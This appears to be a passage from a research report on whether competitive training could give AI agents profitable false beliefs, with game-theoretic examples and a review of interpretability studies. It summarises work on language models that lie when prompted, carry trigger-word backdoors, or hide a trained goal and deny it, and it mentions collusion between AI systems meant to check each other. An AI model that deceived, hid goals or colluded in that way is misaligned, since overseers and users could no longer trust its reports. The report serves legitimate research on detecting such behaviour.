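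After 100,000 training games, the programs played another 100,000 for the analysis. Začiragić and colleagues first counted as a bluff any raise with an unpaired card below ten. The opponent folded immediately to 34 per cent of the first program's bluffs and 36 per cent of the second's. They also used a stricter definition, under which a raise is a bluff if it meets two conditions:

1. The player's hand is weaker than an observer would infer from the raise.
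2. Raising has a higher expected payoff than checking or calling.

The success rates were 39 and 37 per cent by an approximation to this definition. Both programs raised with weak cards because doing so sometimes increased their winnings, though neither had been instructed to deceive.

The following example, an original calculation, shows why such a bluff depends on knowing one's own hand. Ada has a strong card half the time and a weak one otherwise, and Ben has a middling card. There are 2 chips in the pot, and Ada can bet 2 more. If she bets with all of her strong cards and half of her weak ones, a third of her bets are bluffs. Ben gains 4 by calling a bluff and loses 2 by calling a strong hand, so he does equally well on average by calling or folding. If he calls half the time, Ada averages 3 with a strong card and 0 with a weak one, or 1.5 overall. If she never bluffed, he would always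 fold when she bet, and she would average 1.

Now suppose Ada mistakes every weak card for a strong one, and Ben knows it. She always bets, he always calls, and she averages 1. She needs to tell her cards apart to bet on all the strong ones and only some of the weak ones.

However, if Ada mistook exactly half of her weak cards for strong ones, she would bet just as a skilled bluffer does and earn the same 1.5. No one could detect the mistake from her betting record unless she had a further decision to make. For instance, if Ben could raise, a bluffer would fold her weak card, while Ada might call because she thought hers was strong, and lose more.

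Two-player poker is zero-sum, so training on it can reward bluffs but not false beliefs, whereas training on Chicken or the duopoly can reward false beliefs. Začiragić and colleagues recorded only their programs' actions and stopped training before play reached an equilibrium.

In *Emergent World Beliefs*, Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) trained a small GPT-2-type language model on more than two million computer-generated hands of six-player Texas Hold'em. Its task was to fill in missing parts of each hand's record, not to win. They then probed its internal state for the category of a player's hand, such as a pair or two pairs. A linear probe was right about 80 per cent of the time, and a probe with an extra nonlinear step about 98 per cent. The nonlinear probe's estimates of equity, the chance of winning given that the other players' cards are hidden, had a correlation of 0.59 with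 simulated values.

The 98 per cent figure probably overstates how much the model had worked out. A player's cards and the shared cards determine the category, and a nonlinear probe can do part of that calculation itself, especially in the early layers, where Kamel and colleagues found the clearest signal. The equity result is weaker but more relevant, because a bluffer needs to know how likely it is to win. It shows that a network can acquire a rough estimate of its chances of winning just from predicting how hands unfold. But the model never had to play for profit, so the result can't show whether competition would distort that estimate.

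### Language models that know more than they report

Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, compared what language models report with what probes can extract from them. They used Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, whose internal workings are open to researchers, and three kinds of games:

- In repeated two-action games like Chicken, the model sees the payoffs and the opponent's past moves and has to work out how the opponent plays.
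- In a poker game with three players and 20 numbered cards, it has to estimate the opponents' cards.
- In The Chameleon, all players except one know a secret word. Each gives a one-word clue, and then they vote on who doesn't know it.

For each hidden fact, Sobotka and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the activations just before the model chose its move, and also asked the model directly. The probe was more accurate than the model's own answer for four of the five hidden facts. The exception was the secret word, for which they had to use a cruder method of reading the activations.

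The probes, rather than the models, might have done the inference. To check, Sobotka and colleagues fitted the same kind of formula as the probes use to the raw information in the prompt. It did nearly as well as the probes at estimating how often the opponent chose each action, which is little more than counting. It did hardly better than chance at two harder tasks, identifying the opponent's type and the game's Nash equilibrium. The models had therefore done some inference in those cases.

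Nothing in these games rewarded the models for misreporting to the researchers. The gap between the probe and the model's answer could be a bluff, but the simpler explanation is that the models are bad at putting some of their internal estimates into words. To attribute such a gap in a bargaining agent to bluffing, a researcher would need to show that it widens when misreporting benefits the agent.

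The models also made poor use of their estimates. In about 95 per cent of the two-action games, choosing the best response to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model's own play. Some of these gains may be tiny, because a model falls short if it has any chance of choosing the worse action. The size of the shortfall is more informative. Llama closed only 34 per cent of the gap between choosing at random and playing optimally, although its internal estimate was good enough to close nearly all of it. One reason was a bias toward whichever action was labelled A.

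To test whether the estimates influence choices, Sobotka and colleagues shifted the activations along the direction the probe had identified, to represent an opponent who played differently. In the two-action games, this moved the models' choices toward the expected ones in around 70 per cent of trials, where chance would give 50. In the poker game, the effect on gpt-oss was no better than chance. Newer models may use their estimates better. For GPT-5.4 mini, whose activations are not public, the gap between stated beliefs and play largely disappeared with two actions but returned with three.

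These findings complicate the distinction between bluffing and false belief, which assumes that an agent has one estimate and acts on it. These models have an internal estimate, state a less accurate one, and act in ways that follow neither closely. Training such a model for profit could change its actions without changing either estimate.

### Lies that a model makes up for itself

A probe for a particular fact works only if the researcher knows the fact. Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, looks instead for a general sign that a model is contradicting what it knows. The measure, called residual rank, describes how far the activations over a passage spread across many independent patterns instead of a few. If σ₁, σ₂ and so on are the strengths of these patterns, from strongest to weakest, then

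residual rank = 1 − (σ₁ + … + σ₈)/(σ₁ + σ₂ + …).

Nyoma trained one small GPT-2 model to answer correctly unless a trigger word appeared, and then to give a wrong answer. A second model learned only the wrong answers. The first resembles a bluffer, and the second resembles someone with a false belief. Average residual rank was 0.165 when the first model gave wrong answers and 0.077 when the second did, almost the same as the 0.076 for correct answers. If this result holds generally, residual rank can distinguish bluffing from false belief.

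In another experiment, Nyoma told two larger models that they knew the answer to a question but had to make the user believe something false in order to win. The models invented the falsehoods themselves. Qwen2.5-7B lied on 24 of 35 facts and Phi-3-mini on 11. In every case, residual rank was higher than when the same model answered the same question to help a teammate. It stayed high when Nyoma also told the model to make the lie sound natural.

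These results are tentative. Nyoma worked alone, with small models and a few dozen facts. The lying and truthful conditions also used different prompts, and a different prompt can change the activations by itself. In the GPT-2 comparison, only the lying model's questions contained the trigger word. To check whether longer prompts explained the difference, Nyoma padded the honest prompts in an experiment with role-played lies, and the gap remained. But the padding repeated the same filler word, which adds little variety, and residual rank measures variety. Uncertainty can also raise residual rank. On all three of the larger models that Nyoma tested, wrong guesses had higher average residual rank than correct answers, though on Phi-3-mini every lie scored higher still. The models were instructed to deceive, so the experiments show how a lie might look from inside but not whether competition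 would lead a model to lie or to be mistaken.

### Playing a part and believing it

Training can also make a model assert falsehoods as part of a character. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tests whether this changes what the model represents as true. The paper uses 15 characters, ten of them historical figures such as Darwin. It compares false statements that each character would have accepted, such as that a "luminiferous aether" carries light waves, with false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected.

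They trained their probe to separate 800 true statements from 800 false ones, none of them about the characters. They scaled its output so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. A design like this can reveal a false belief because the fitting doesn't use the statements under test.

When prompted to be a character, Llama 3.3 70B adopted the identity completely in conversation, but its representation of truth hardly changed. The table gives the effects of three kinds of further training on the same model. The first column shows how far the false statements moved, on average, toward the true end of the scale. The others show how often the model stood by a false claim when challenged and how often it reasoned from the claim when answering a related question.

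| Training | Movement toward true | Stood by the claim | Reasoned from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 sample answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Open Character Training starts with a written description of the character's outlook. It rewards the model for answers that fit the description over its ordinary ones, then trains it on descriptions of itself in character. Emergent misalignment is a side effect in which training on a narrow set of harmful examples, here bad medical advice, makes a model malicious in general. The movement in the emergent misalignment row is for claims that deny historical atrocities or praise those responsible, while the other two figures cover a wider range of false claims.

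After the lightest training, the model often withdrew a false claim when challenged but stayed in character, as an actor might. After Open Character Training, it also denied modern facts 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did. This goes beyond acting, but a movement of 0.12 is still far from treating the claims as true.

The emergent misalignment result is the most relevant to profitable mistakes. The medical examples contained nothing about atrocities, yet training on them shifted the model's representation of claims about atrocities. Training for one thing can therefore change what a model represents as true about something else, and competitive training might do the same. But no other agent reacted to these models' beliefs, so the experiment doesn't show whether a counterpart's reactions would favour such a change.

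Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may measure how plausible a statement sounds, not whether the model believes it. The behavioural tests give some independent evidence that it tracks belief. The model stood by a claim about 7 per cent of the time when its probe score was one standard deviation below average, and about 27 per cent when it was one above. This relationship is weak, so a researcher can infer little about a single claim from its score.

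### What would count as a lie

To evaluate even a reliable probe, researchers need examples they can confidently label as lies or honest statements. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that such examples are lacking.

Deceptive behaviour need not involve any thought about the audience. A dog may learn that whining at the door gets it into the garden without considering what its owner will infer, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to think. To tell these cases apart, Smith and colleagues suggest changing what the audience believes and checking whether the behaviour changes too. Whether an agent considers its audience matters less for distinguishing feigned beliefs from false ones, because a poker program that raises out of habit is not necessarily mistaken about its card.

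The second reason is that a model may treat a test as fiction. Gemini 2.5 Pro, playing a secret service agent who has to reassure the President, described its own posture and steady voice along with its false answer. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would write prompts like those in the test set, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. The same objection applies to Nyoma's bluffing game. If the models treated it as a story, residual rank may indicate storytelling rather than deceit.

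The third is that a prompt can change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. When they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, the effect was much weaker. They conclude that the first prompt seems to have changed Gemini's belief about itself. A researcher who compared Gemini's answers across prompts might call a sincere mistake a lie.

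Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, avoid some of these problems by looking for knowing falsehoods, meaning statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its purpose. They attribute a belief to a model if at least one of three conditions holds:

1. The conversation contains clear evidence for it, such as the output of a tool.
2. The model states it when the researchers remove whatever pressure it was under to say the opposite.
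3. The model could not have done well in its training without absorbing it.

They trained their probes on about 153,000 conversations, mostly with falsehoods of the first kind, and tested them on cases where nothing in the conversation reveals the lie. One test used eight versions of a model, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny it, so the same denial could be a lie from one version and the truth from another. For five of the eight, the probe scored a random lie higher than a random honest denial more than 90 per cent of the time. It did worse on the others, falling to 63 per cent in the lowest case. A much simpler measure, how strongly the model favoured "yes" or "no" when asked whether it had answered truthfully, did about as well overall.

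In one version, the goal was active only when the instructions said the user was a business customer. When such a customer asked about the goal, the probe separated lies from honest denials almost perfectly. When a free user asked, the model also denied having the goal, but the probe rarely flagged the denial as a lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the character the model adopts with free users may believe it has no such goal.

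This possibility makes the second condition difficult to apply to bargaining. An agent might overrate its prospects only while bargaining, as Parfit's father was irrational only while the robber was in the house. It would then give an accurate estimate in a neutral setting, and the test would classify its sincere overestimate as a lie. If competitive training had distorted the estimate everywhere, the agent would give the same wrong answer in both settings. The test would correctly classify it as honest but would not show that its belief was false.

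An agent's later report is also weak evidence of what it believed earlier. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a model told to choose a secret number and reply only "DONE". If its replies contain no randomness until the researcher asks for the number, its internal state before the question is identical in every run. Once randomness enters the final answer, the model may still give a different number each time, in which case it cannot have chosen those numbers earlier. The same caution applies to probes that take their reading after a follow-up question, because the question itself changes the activations.

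### Competitive training against a counterpart that reacts

None of these studies tests whether competitive training changes a model's internal beliefs when a counterpart reacts to them. The poker programs trained against opponents that reacted, but nobody measured the programs' internal estimates. Sobotka and colleagues measured the estimates of models they had not trained to compete. In the two-action games, the opponents played fixed strategies. The bargaining experiments trained models to make a profit and scored only their offers and messages.

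The test looks feasible. One of the models that Sturgeon and colleagues probed, Qwen3 8B, is also the one that the bargaining researchers trained. It could run firm 1 in the duopoly, with profit as its only reward, against three kinds of rival:

- A rival that makes 4 units whatever firm 1 believes gives training no reason to distort firm 1's estimate.
- A rival that responds to what firm 1 says about demand, and believes it, rewards a bluff.
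- A rival that can detect firm 1's real estimate rewards a real mistake, such as overrating demand by 3.

In the last case, a preference for high output that the rival could detect would be as profitable as a mistaken estimate, so the probe would have to distinguish the two. The researchers would fit the probe on market estimates outside the game, for the reason given earlier, and apply it before and after training. This would not show how a real counterpart could obtain and use such a reading.

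Finding an internal estimate of 15 when demand is 12 would not be enough to show that the mistaken estimate causes firm 1's extra profit, given how weakly the models in the strategic games acted on their estimates. The researchers would also have to change the estimate back to 12 and see whether output fell from 6 units to 4.5, the best response to a rival making 3. If output stayed at 6, the extra profit would have some other cause.

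## Commitment devices that replace false beliefs

A firm that can visibly bind its own output can earn the first-mover payoff without overestimating demand. Suppose firm 1 knows that the price is 12 minus total output, but has signed a contract that forces it to make 6 units. Firm 2 makes 3 in response, whatever the reason for firm 1's output, so firm 1 earns 18, as much as it earned when it overestimated demand by 3.

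### What the mistake costs elsewhere

A contract covers only the output it specifies, while a firm's beliefs about customers affect many of its decisions. Suppose that firm 1 also sells in a second town, where demand is the same but firm 1 has no rival. The table shows firm 1's profit in each town, calculated for this report.

| Firm 1 | Town with a rival | Town without a rival | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
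| Accurate, not bound | 16 | 36 | 52 |
| Overrates demand by 3 | 18 | 33.75 | 51.75 |
| Accurate, bound to make 6 units in the first town | 18 | 36 | 54 |

The mistake raises the firm's profit by 2 in the first town but lowers it by 2.25 in the second, where the firm makes 7.5 units instead of 6. A smaller mistake could increase its total profit. The best one, about 1.4, raises the total to 52.9, but the bound firm earns 54.

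The mistake can also cost the firm money in the town where it helps. The firm expects to sell its 6 units there at a price of 6, so it would pay up to 36 for a licence to trade there, although it would earn only 18. If it were wrong only about this town, it would avoid the loss in the other town but could still overpay for the licence.

### Hiring a manager with different incentives

Economists call it strategic delegation when an owner gives a decision to someone with different incentives, like the manager who earned a bonus on every unit sold. The standard model is from Fershtman and Judd's *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987). Two owners who care only about profit each write a contract for a manager. The managers then learn the state of the market and each other's contracts, and choose how much to produce.

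Each contract rewards a mixture of profit and sales revenue. If profit has weight α and revenue has weight 1 − α, the manager treats a unit cost of c as if it were αc. The firms in the duopoly had no costs, so their profit and revenue were the same. Suppose instead that each unit costs 6 to make and the price is 18 minus total output, so the profit on each unit is still 12 minus total output. If firm 1's owner weights profit and revenue equally, her manager acts as though a unit cost 3, even though he knows it costs 6. He makes 6 units, the rival's profit-maximising manager makes 3, and firm 1 earns 18.

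When both owners do this, each puts a weight of 0.6 on profit and earns 11.52. Each firm earned the same amount when both held their most profitable false beliefs, so delegation, like false belief, helps a firm that uses it alone but leaves both worse off when both use it. If managers of competing brands set prices instead of quantities, owners penalise sales rather than reward them. Prices rise, and both firms earn more than they would with ordinary managers.

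These incentives can differ from one market to the next, unlike a general optimism about customers. Fershtman and Judd find that a monopolist pays its manager for profit alone, and that the distortion in managers' incentives disappears as the number of competing firms grows. An owner with shops in both towns could therefore sign a different contract for each.

### Contracts and automatic enforcement

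A contract that fixes output is easier to write, but it stops the firm from adjusting to news. Suppose the price is either 9 or 15 minus total output, with equal probability, and both firms find out which before they produce. (The figures are an original calculation.) With a profit-maximising manager, firm 1's average profit is 17. A contract binding it to 6 units raises this to 18. If the owner instead pays the manager a bonus of 3 per unit, the manager makes 5 units in the bad case and 7 in the good one, and average profit is 19. Fershtman and Judd rely on this kind of uncertainty to explain why owners would use incentives rather than fix output. Without uncertainty, both owners could bind their firms to 4 units, and neither could gain by signing a different contract.

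Sandholm and Lesser (2001), in *Leveled Commitment Contracts and Strategic Breach*, raise the same problem for software that negotiates on someone's behalf. Binding contracts don't allow for later events, and contracts that list every contingency are often impractical. Sandholm and Lesser propose contracts that bind to a chosen degree, for example through a penalty for withdrawing, like the house buyer's forfeit. In the duopoly, the penalty would have to be at least 2.25 to hold firm 1 to its commitment, because once firm 2 has settled on 3 units, firm 1 could raise its profit from 18 to 20.25 by cutting its output to 4.5.

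Software can also enforce a contract without a court. A smart contract is a program that carries out its terms when stated conditions occur. It runs on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain together. Interested parties can still interfere, because whoever decides the order of transactions on the ledger can profit by rearranging them, much as Schelling's seller could pay the third party to cancel the buyer's bet.

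### Programs that read each other's code

Binding oneself to a fixed action is useless in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose Ada and Ben each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. If Ada binds herself to cooperate, Ben defects and she gets 0. Heller and Winter showed that false beliefs about Ben wouldn't help her either. To do better than mutual defection, Ada needs a commitment that depends on Ben's commitment.

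*Program equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) starts from the fact that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Ada and Ben each submit a program to play for them, and each program receives the other's source code. Suppose they submit the same program, which cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. They both get 3. If Ben submits anything else, Ada's program defects and he gets at most 1. The same is true for Ada, so neither gains by switching and the pair is an equilibrium.

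This program compares text, so an extra space in Ben's file would make Ada's program defect against one that behaves identically. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) built agents that cooperate if they can prove that the other will cooperate, whatever its code looks like. In *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022) studied programs that search only for proofs up to a fixed length. Two copies of such a program both cooperate if the search is long enough, even though each cooperates only after proving that the other does.

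The reason is Löb's theorem, which says that if a formal system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. If the statement that both programs cooperate had a short enough proof, each program would find the proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The system can verify this from the code, so by the theorem it can prove that both cooperate, and the programs find that proof.

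A simpler method is to run the other program. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed a program that cooperates with a small probability and otherwise simulates the other program's play against it and copies the result. The small probability stops two copies from simulating each other for ever, and they always end up cooperating. If it is 5 per cent, a program that always defects gets 1.2 on average, instead of the 3 it would get from mutual cooperation. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call Tennenholtz's equilibria very brittle. They find programs that simulate their opponents relatively robust, partly because such programs respond in the same way to any two opponents that behave the same.

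Programs that read each other's code would also change the duopoly. If each firm's program makes 3 units against a copy of itself and 6 against anything else, both firms earn 18, while a firm that submits a different program earns at most 9. Only one of the firms could earn 18 by being wrong about demand. The firms gain at the expense of customers, who pay 6 instead of 4. (This is an original calculation.) Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, worry about this kind of collusion between AI systems that are supposed to check each other. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, programs received only partial information about each other. When programs received more information, more cooperation was possible in equilibrium, and more emerged when successful programs spread.

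Language models can already read such programs fairly well. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested models on the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, asking whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time when the strategies' names were hidden, and 84 per cent when every name in the code was scrambled. Predicting how a program will respond to one's own program is harder, and a commitment that the other side misreads is no more useful than one kept secret.

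Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents based on one model, Kimi K2, write programs for each other over ten rounds of revision. They told some agents to deceive when it would help them, for instance through misleading code. These agents tried feints but did not do much better than their opponents. Each pairing had ten runs, so the result is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that bluffing is difficult when the other side can read the bluffer's code.

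### Revealing information on conditions

Programs that read code can also address disputes that arise from private information. In the crisis described earlier, a country went to war half the time because it could not tell whether its enemy's army was strong or weak. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, adapt that example and ask why a strong country would not prove its strength. In their version, the strong country has a weak point that inspectors assessing its army would discover. The inspectors' government could then attack that point, so the strong country keeps them out and war follows.

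DiGiovanni and Clifton give each side a device that reveals its private information only if the other side's device meets certain conditions. With the figures used earlier, a strong country could reveal its army only to a rival whose program is bound to demand no more than 20 and to leave the weak point alone. The strong country then keeps 80 instead of an expected 70, and the rival gets 20 instead of an expected 10. A weak country still gives up 90, so the rival averages 55 instead of 50, and nobody fights. The division of 80 and 20 is this report's own illustration. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that devices of this kind can support any efficient outcome that gives each player at least what it could get while the others punished it. In their proof, if a player submits a different device, the others withhold their information from that player and punish it.

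They also describe the obstacles. An agent has to demonstrate that the code it shows really governs its behaviour. To keep the other side from reading the secret directly from the code, they suggest storing the secret separately, or having copies of both agents inspect each other in a sealed environment that deletes its contents if a copy tries to leak anything. Developers who work separately may build devices that can't recognise each other. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that neither human institutions nor the AI systems of the time had the transparency their theory requires.

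### Agents that learn to commit

Whether learning agents would use a commitment device if they had one is a separate matter. Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment*, trained agents in games where each round has three stages:

1. Every agent proposes an action for itself.
2. Every agent sees all the proposals and decides whether to commit to the joint plan.
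3. If all of them commit, the environment carries out the plan. Otherwise, each agent chooses freely.

In the prisoner's dilemma, the agents learned to almost always propose cooperation and commit to it. They declined the plan when their partner proposed to defect, and they defected whenever there was no joint commitment. Agents that learned independently without the device ended up defecting, as did agents that could offer each other payments.

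In another game, no single-round plan benefited both players, because any gain for one meant a loss for the other. The agents did better once they could commit to several rounds at a time, taking turns so that each gained 2 in one round and lost 1 in the next. In a game where each agent could contribute to a common fund, groups of two to ten agreed on joint plans more than 99 per cent of the time.

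Zhu and colleagues built perfect enforcement into the environment, so their results show that agents can learn to use such a device but not that one is available. In the version for larger groups, training penalised proposals that would leave any agent worse off than acting alone, which goes beyond self-interest. The device also requires consent. A firm could use it to agree on a cartel, but not to push an unwilling rival down to 3 units, which a false belief or a one-sided contract can do.

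### Choosing an AI that cannot defect

People can also commit by choosing an AI agent that others can see is restricted. Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, model people who meet at random and play a prisoner's dilemma through AI agents. Each person chooses either a "moral" AI that can only cooperate or one that can also defect, and the other player sees the choice. Some people are selfish, and the rest are conditional cooperators, who value mutual cooperation for its own sake but defect if they expect the other player to.

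With the payoffs above, and a value of 3 for mutual cooperation, conditional cooperators can cooperate without AI only if they make up at least half the population. With the moral AI, some cooperation occurs whenever they make up more than a sixth. If they make up 40 per cent, Ao and Wu's formula implies that 70 per cent of them choose the moral AI. The rest cooperate when they see the moral AI but defect against unrestricted agents.

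The restriction also answers the objection that others can fake a profitable belief. A selfish person can display the moral AI only by giving up the chance to defect, so in this model none of them choose it. Selfish people still benefit from the technology, because they can defect against those who use it. In the 40 per cent example, conditional cooperators earn 1.31 on average and selfish people 2.12. Without AI, both would have earned 1. Ao and Wu call the technology self-liquidating because, if the types that earn more become more common, conditional cooperators decline to a sixth of the population and nobody chooses the moral AI any more.

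They also find that demand for the moral AI disappears sooner, at a third instead of a sixth, if people see the other side's choice only half the time. An AI whose restriction occasionally fails is slightly more attractive to its users, because it still persuades others to cooperate and sometimes lets its owner defect. If people can refuse to deal with anyone who uses an unrestricted AI, there is an equilibrium in which everyone chooses the moral AI and earns 3, but equilibria that favour selfish people remain. The moral AI can be exploited because it cooperates with everyone. Tennenholtz's program avoids this by cooperating only with copies of itself, and the right to refuse gives the moral AI's users some of the same protection.

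### When a false belief might still be the better device

A commitment needs something to hold the agent to it. Two governments in a crisis have no court above them, and courts won't enforce every promise between firms. Fershtman and Judd note that paying a manager to raise a competitor's profit might be illegal, because it would so clearly be a way to collude. A seller that sincerely underestimates how much its customers care about price has no such contract for a regulator to find.

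A contract may also fail as a commitment if rivals can't see it. If firm 2 doesn't know that firm 1 has bound itself to 6 units, it makes 4, and firm 1 earns only 12. Telling firm 2 about a contract it can't inspect doesn't help, because if firm 2 believed the claim and made 3 units, firm 1's owner would earn more with a contract for 4.5. Firm 2 can work this out, so both firms make 4. Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, argues that unobservable contracts can't serve as commitments if owner and agent have the same preferences over income and effort and everyone knows that some contract solves the ordinary problems between them. He adds that these conditions usually fail, and that clauses owners include only to share risk or motivate agents may then bind the agents in their dealings with others. For example, if rivals know that firms in a trade must pay commission to get any effort from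 their salesmen, they can expect aggressive selling without seeing the contracts.

Even a published contract is useless as a commitment if the parties can secretly change it. Once firm 2 has decided on 3 units, firm 1's owner and manager can tear up the contract, make 4.5 units and share the extra profit of 2.25. If firm 2 expects this, it won't cut its output. A false belief avoids this problem because an owner who overestimates demand by 3 thinks 6 units is the best response to her rival's 3, so she doesn't want to change her output. But her rival has to be able to see what she believes, which is usually harder than reading a contract. The belief is the better device only where others can judge what she believes more easily than they can detect a secret change to a contract.

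Some situations are too varied for any rule. An envoy to a long negotiation will face proposals that nobody foresaw, and his government may have no figure, like units sold, on which to base his pay. An exaggerated view of his country's strength would make him firm about all the proposals. In the example with uncertain demand, a firm that overrates demand by 3 in both cases earns 19, as much as one that pays a bonus and more than one with a fixed output. However, a government could also send someone who is proud or stubborn, and his reports on the other side's army would be more reliable than those of an envoy with exaggerated beliefs.

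A false belief may also cost less than a contract because it doesn't have to be written or enforced. Suppose firm 1 has rivals in ten towns and none in an eleventh. Overrating demand by 3 everywhere gains it 20 in the ten towns and loses it 2.25 in the eleventh, while contracts in the ten towns gain it 20 before their costs. The mistake is therefore more profitable if each contract costs more than 0.225 to write and enforce. This assumes that all ten rivals notice the mistake. In any town where the rival doesn't, the mistake lowers the firm's profit.

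## Whether training and inspection would push AI agents toward false beliefs

A developer could give an agent a profitable mistake on purpose, for example by writing in its instructions that the price is 15 minus total output when it is really 12 minus total output. But the same developer could write "make 6 units", which would have the same effect on a rival that reads the instructions and would do no harm in other markets. A false belief is more likely to arise by accident, if training rewards profit and a mistaken agent happens to earn more. Three conditions would have to hold:

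1. Counterparts react to the agent's own beliefs during training, early enough to affect its reward.
2. The false belief is easier to learn than a bold policy combined with an accurate estimate.
3. The error costs little in the agent's other work.

### Whether counterparts react in time

Overestimating demand raises firm 1's profit only after its rival reacts by cutting output. A training algorithm that scores firm 1 on single meetings with a rival whose behaviour is fixed would therefore remove the error.

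Heller and Winter assume, like the evolutionary models described earlier, that behaviour adjusts much faster than beliefs spread. In one of their examples, two partners each choose an effort between 0 and 1. At one value of the cost of effort, each partner's best response is 80 per cent of the other's effort, so partners with accurate beliefs end up making no effort and earning nothing. In a biased-belief equilibrium, each partner overrates the other's effort by a quarter, up to the maximum of 1. Both then choose 0.8 and earn 0.24.

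An accurate newcomer to this population cuts its effort to 0.64 and at first earns 0.256, more than the residents earn. Its partners then cut their effort to 0.64 too, and the newcomer's payoff falls to 0.154. Both sides keep cutting until neither makes any effort. (The payoffs are this report's own calculations from Heller and Winter's formula.) Selection would spread the accurate belief if it were based on first meetings, but the false one if it acted only after partners had adjusted.

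Self-play, in which a program trains against copies of itself, is best known from chess, Go and poker, which are zero-sum games. Heller and Winter's result that false beliefs gain nothing in such games holds however likely the players are to detect them. In the duopoly, self-play has a different problem, which is that both copies share any mistake. If both overrate demand by 3, each earns 10. If both underrated it by 3, each would make 3 units and earn 18, as a cartel would, so a method that scored programs by how well two copies do together would favour underrating demand. Ordinary reinforcement learning would not usually find this outcome, because it adjusts each copy toward its best response to the other, which leads both back to 4 units.

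The bargaining experiments by Miceli-Barone and colleagues came closer to the first condition. Their trained seller faced a buyer that reacted to it in every round, but only to its messages and prices. The seller could therefore gain from a high price or a misleading message, whatever its internal estimate. The agents that Zhu and colleagues trained also saw each other's proposals but not each other's beliefs. Much of the reinforcement learning that developers apply to language models involves no other agent. It uses tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a checker scores the answer and a false belief about the problem can only lower the reward.

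Selection after release fits the condition better. Thousands of copies of a commercial agent may deal with counterparts who know whose product they are facing and remember how it behaved. Conitzer (2016), in *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment*, describes the same reasoning in security models, where researchers assume that an attacker can watch a defender long enough to learn how often she takes each action. If a developer kept whichever version of its agent earned the most for customers, selection would resemble Heller and Winter's slow process. But developers choose among few versions, which differ in many ways, so a small gain from one mistaken estimate would be hard to distinguish from the effects of the other differences.

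### Whether a mistake is easier to learn than boldness

If firm 1 estimates demand correctly but learns to produce more than the estimate justifies, it earns the same reward as if it overestimated demand, so the reward does not directly favor the mistaken estimate. Training will probably produce whichever change is easier to make.

For a single decision, it seems easier to train an agent to be bolder than to train it to hold a false belief. The seller that Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained seems to have learned to ask for more in general rather than to misjudge buyers, although nobody measured its estimates. Sobotka and colleagues found that language models' choices follow their internal estimates only loosely. In such a model, distorting the estimate would be an inefficient way to change the choice.

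A mistake can be easier to learn than bold behavior when many decisions depend on one estimate. An agent that runs a firm might set output, hire workers and bid for sites. If it overrates demand, it will be bolder in all three, whereas it might otherwise have to learn boldness separately for each. But the error also does more harm, because it affects decisions that no rival observes. The second and third conditions therefore tend to conflict. An error general enough to be easy to learn is likely to do harm outside competition, and the agent would have to learn an error confined to competition as a special case.

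The conflict is only partial. The model that Hollinsworth and colleagues studied had learned to behave differently in one setting, following a hidden goal only with business customers. But its developers trained it to do so, and nobody tested whether profit would favour such a narrow distortion.

### A rival that notices some of the time

Even if training met all three conditions, the reward for a mistake would depend on how often rivals notice it. Suppose the rival is accurate and detects firm 1's bias with probability p. Otherwise it assumes that firm 1 is accurate too and makes 4 units. Firm 1 does not know whether the rival has noticed. (In the earlier example of partial recognition, the firm did know, which made a somewhat larger bias worthwhile.)

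A bias of b leads firm 1 to make x = 2b/(4 − p) units more than the usual 4. If the rival doesn't notice, firm 1's profit falls by x². If the rival notices, it cuts its own output by x/2, and firm 1's profit changes by 2x − x²/2. On average, firm 1 earns

16 + 2px − (1 − p/2)x².

This is highest when b = p(4 − p)/(2 − p), which gives firm 1 a true profit of 2(4 − p)²/(2 − p). The table shows the results of this original calculation, along with firm 1's profit if it kept a bias of 3, the best choice when the rival always notices.

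| Chance of detection | Best bias | Profit with best bias | Profit with a bias of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 16 | 13.75 |
| 0.1 | 0.21 | 16.01 | 14.06 |
| 0.5 | 1.17 | 16.33 | 15.51 |
| 1 | 3 | 18 | 18 |

Some bias is profitable whenever the rival has any chance of detecting it, and Heller and Winter prove the same for a firm that misjudges its rival's output. But if the chance of detection is p, the most profitable bias adds only 2p²/(2 − p) to profit, so when detection is rare, halving the chance cuts the gain to about a quarter. At a 10 per cent chance, the gain is less than 0.1 per cent, which random variation in training could easily hide. A bias of 3 loses money unless the rival detects it more than about 61 per cent of the time.

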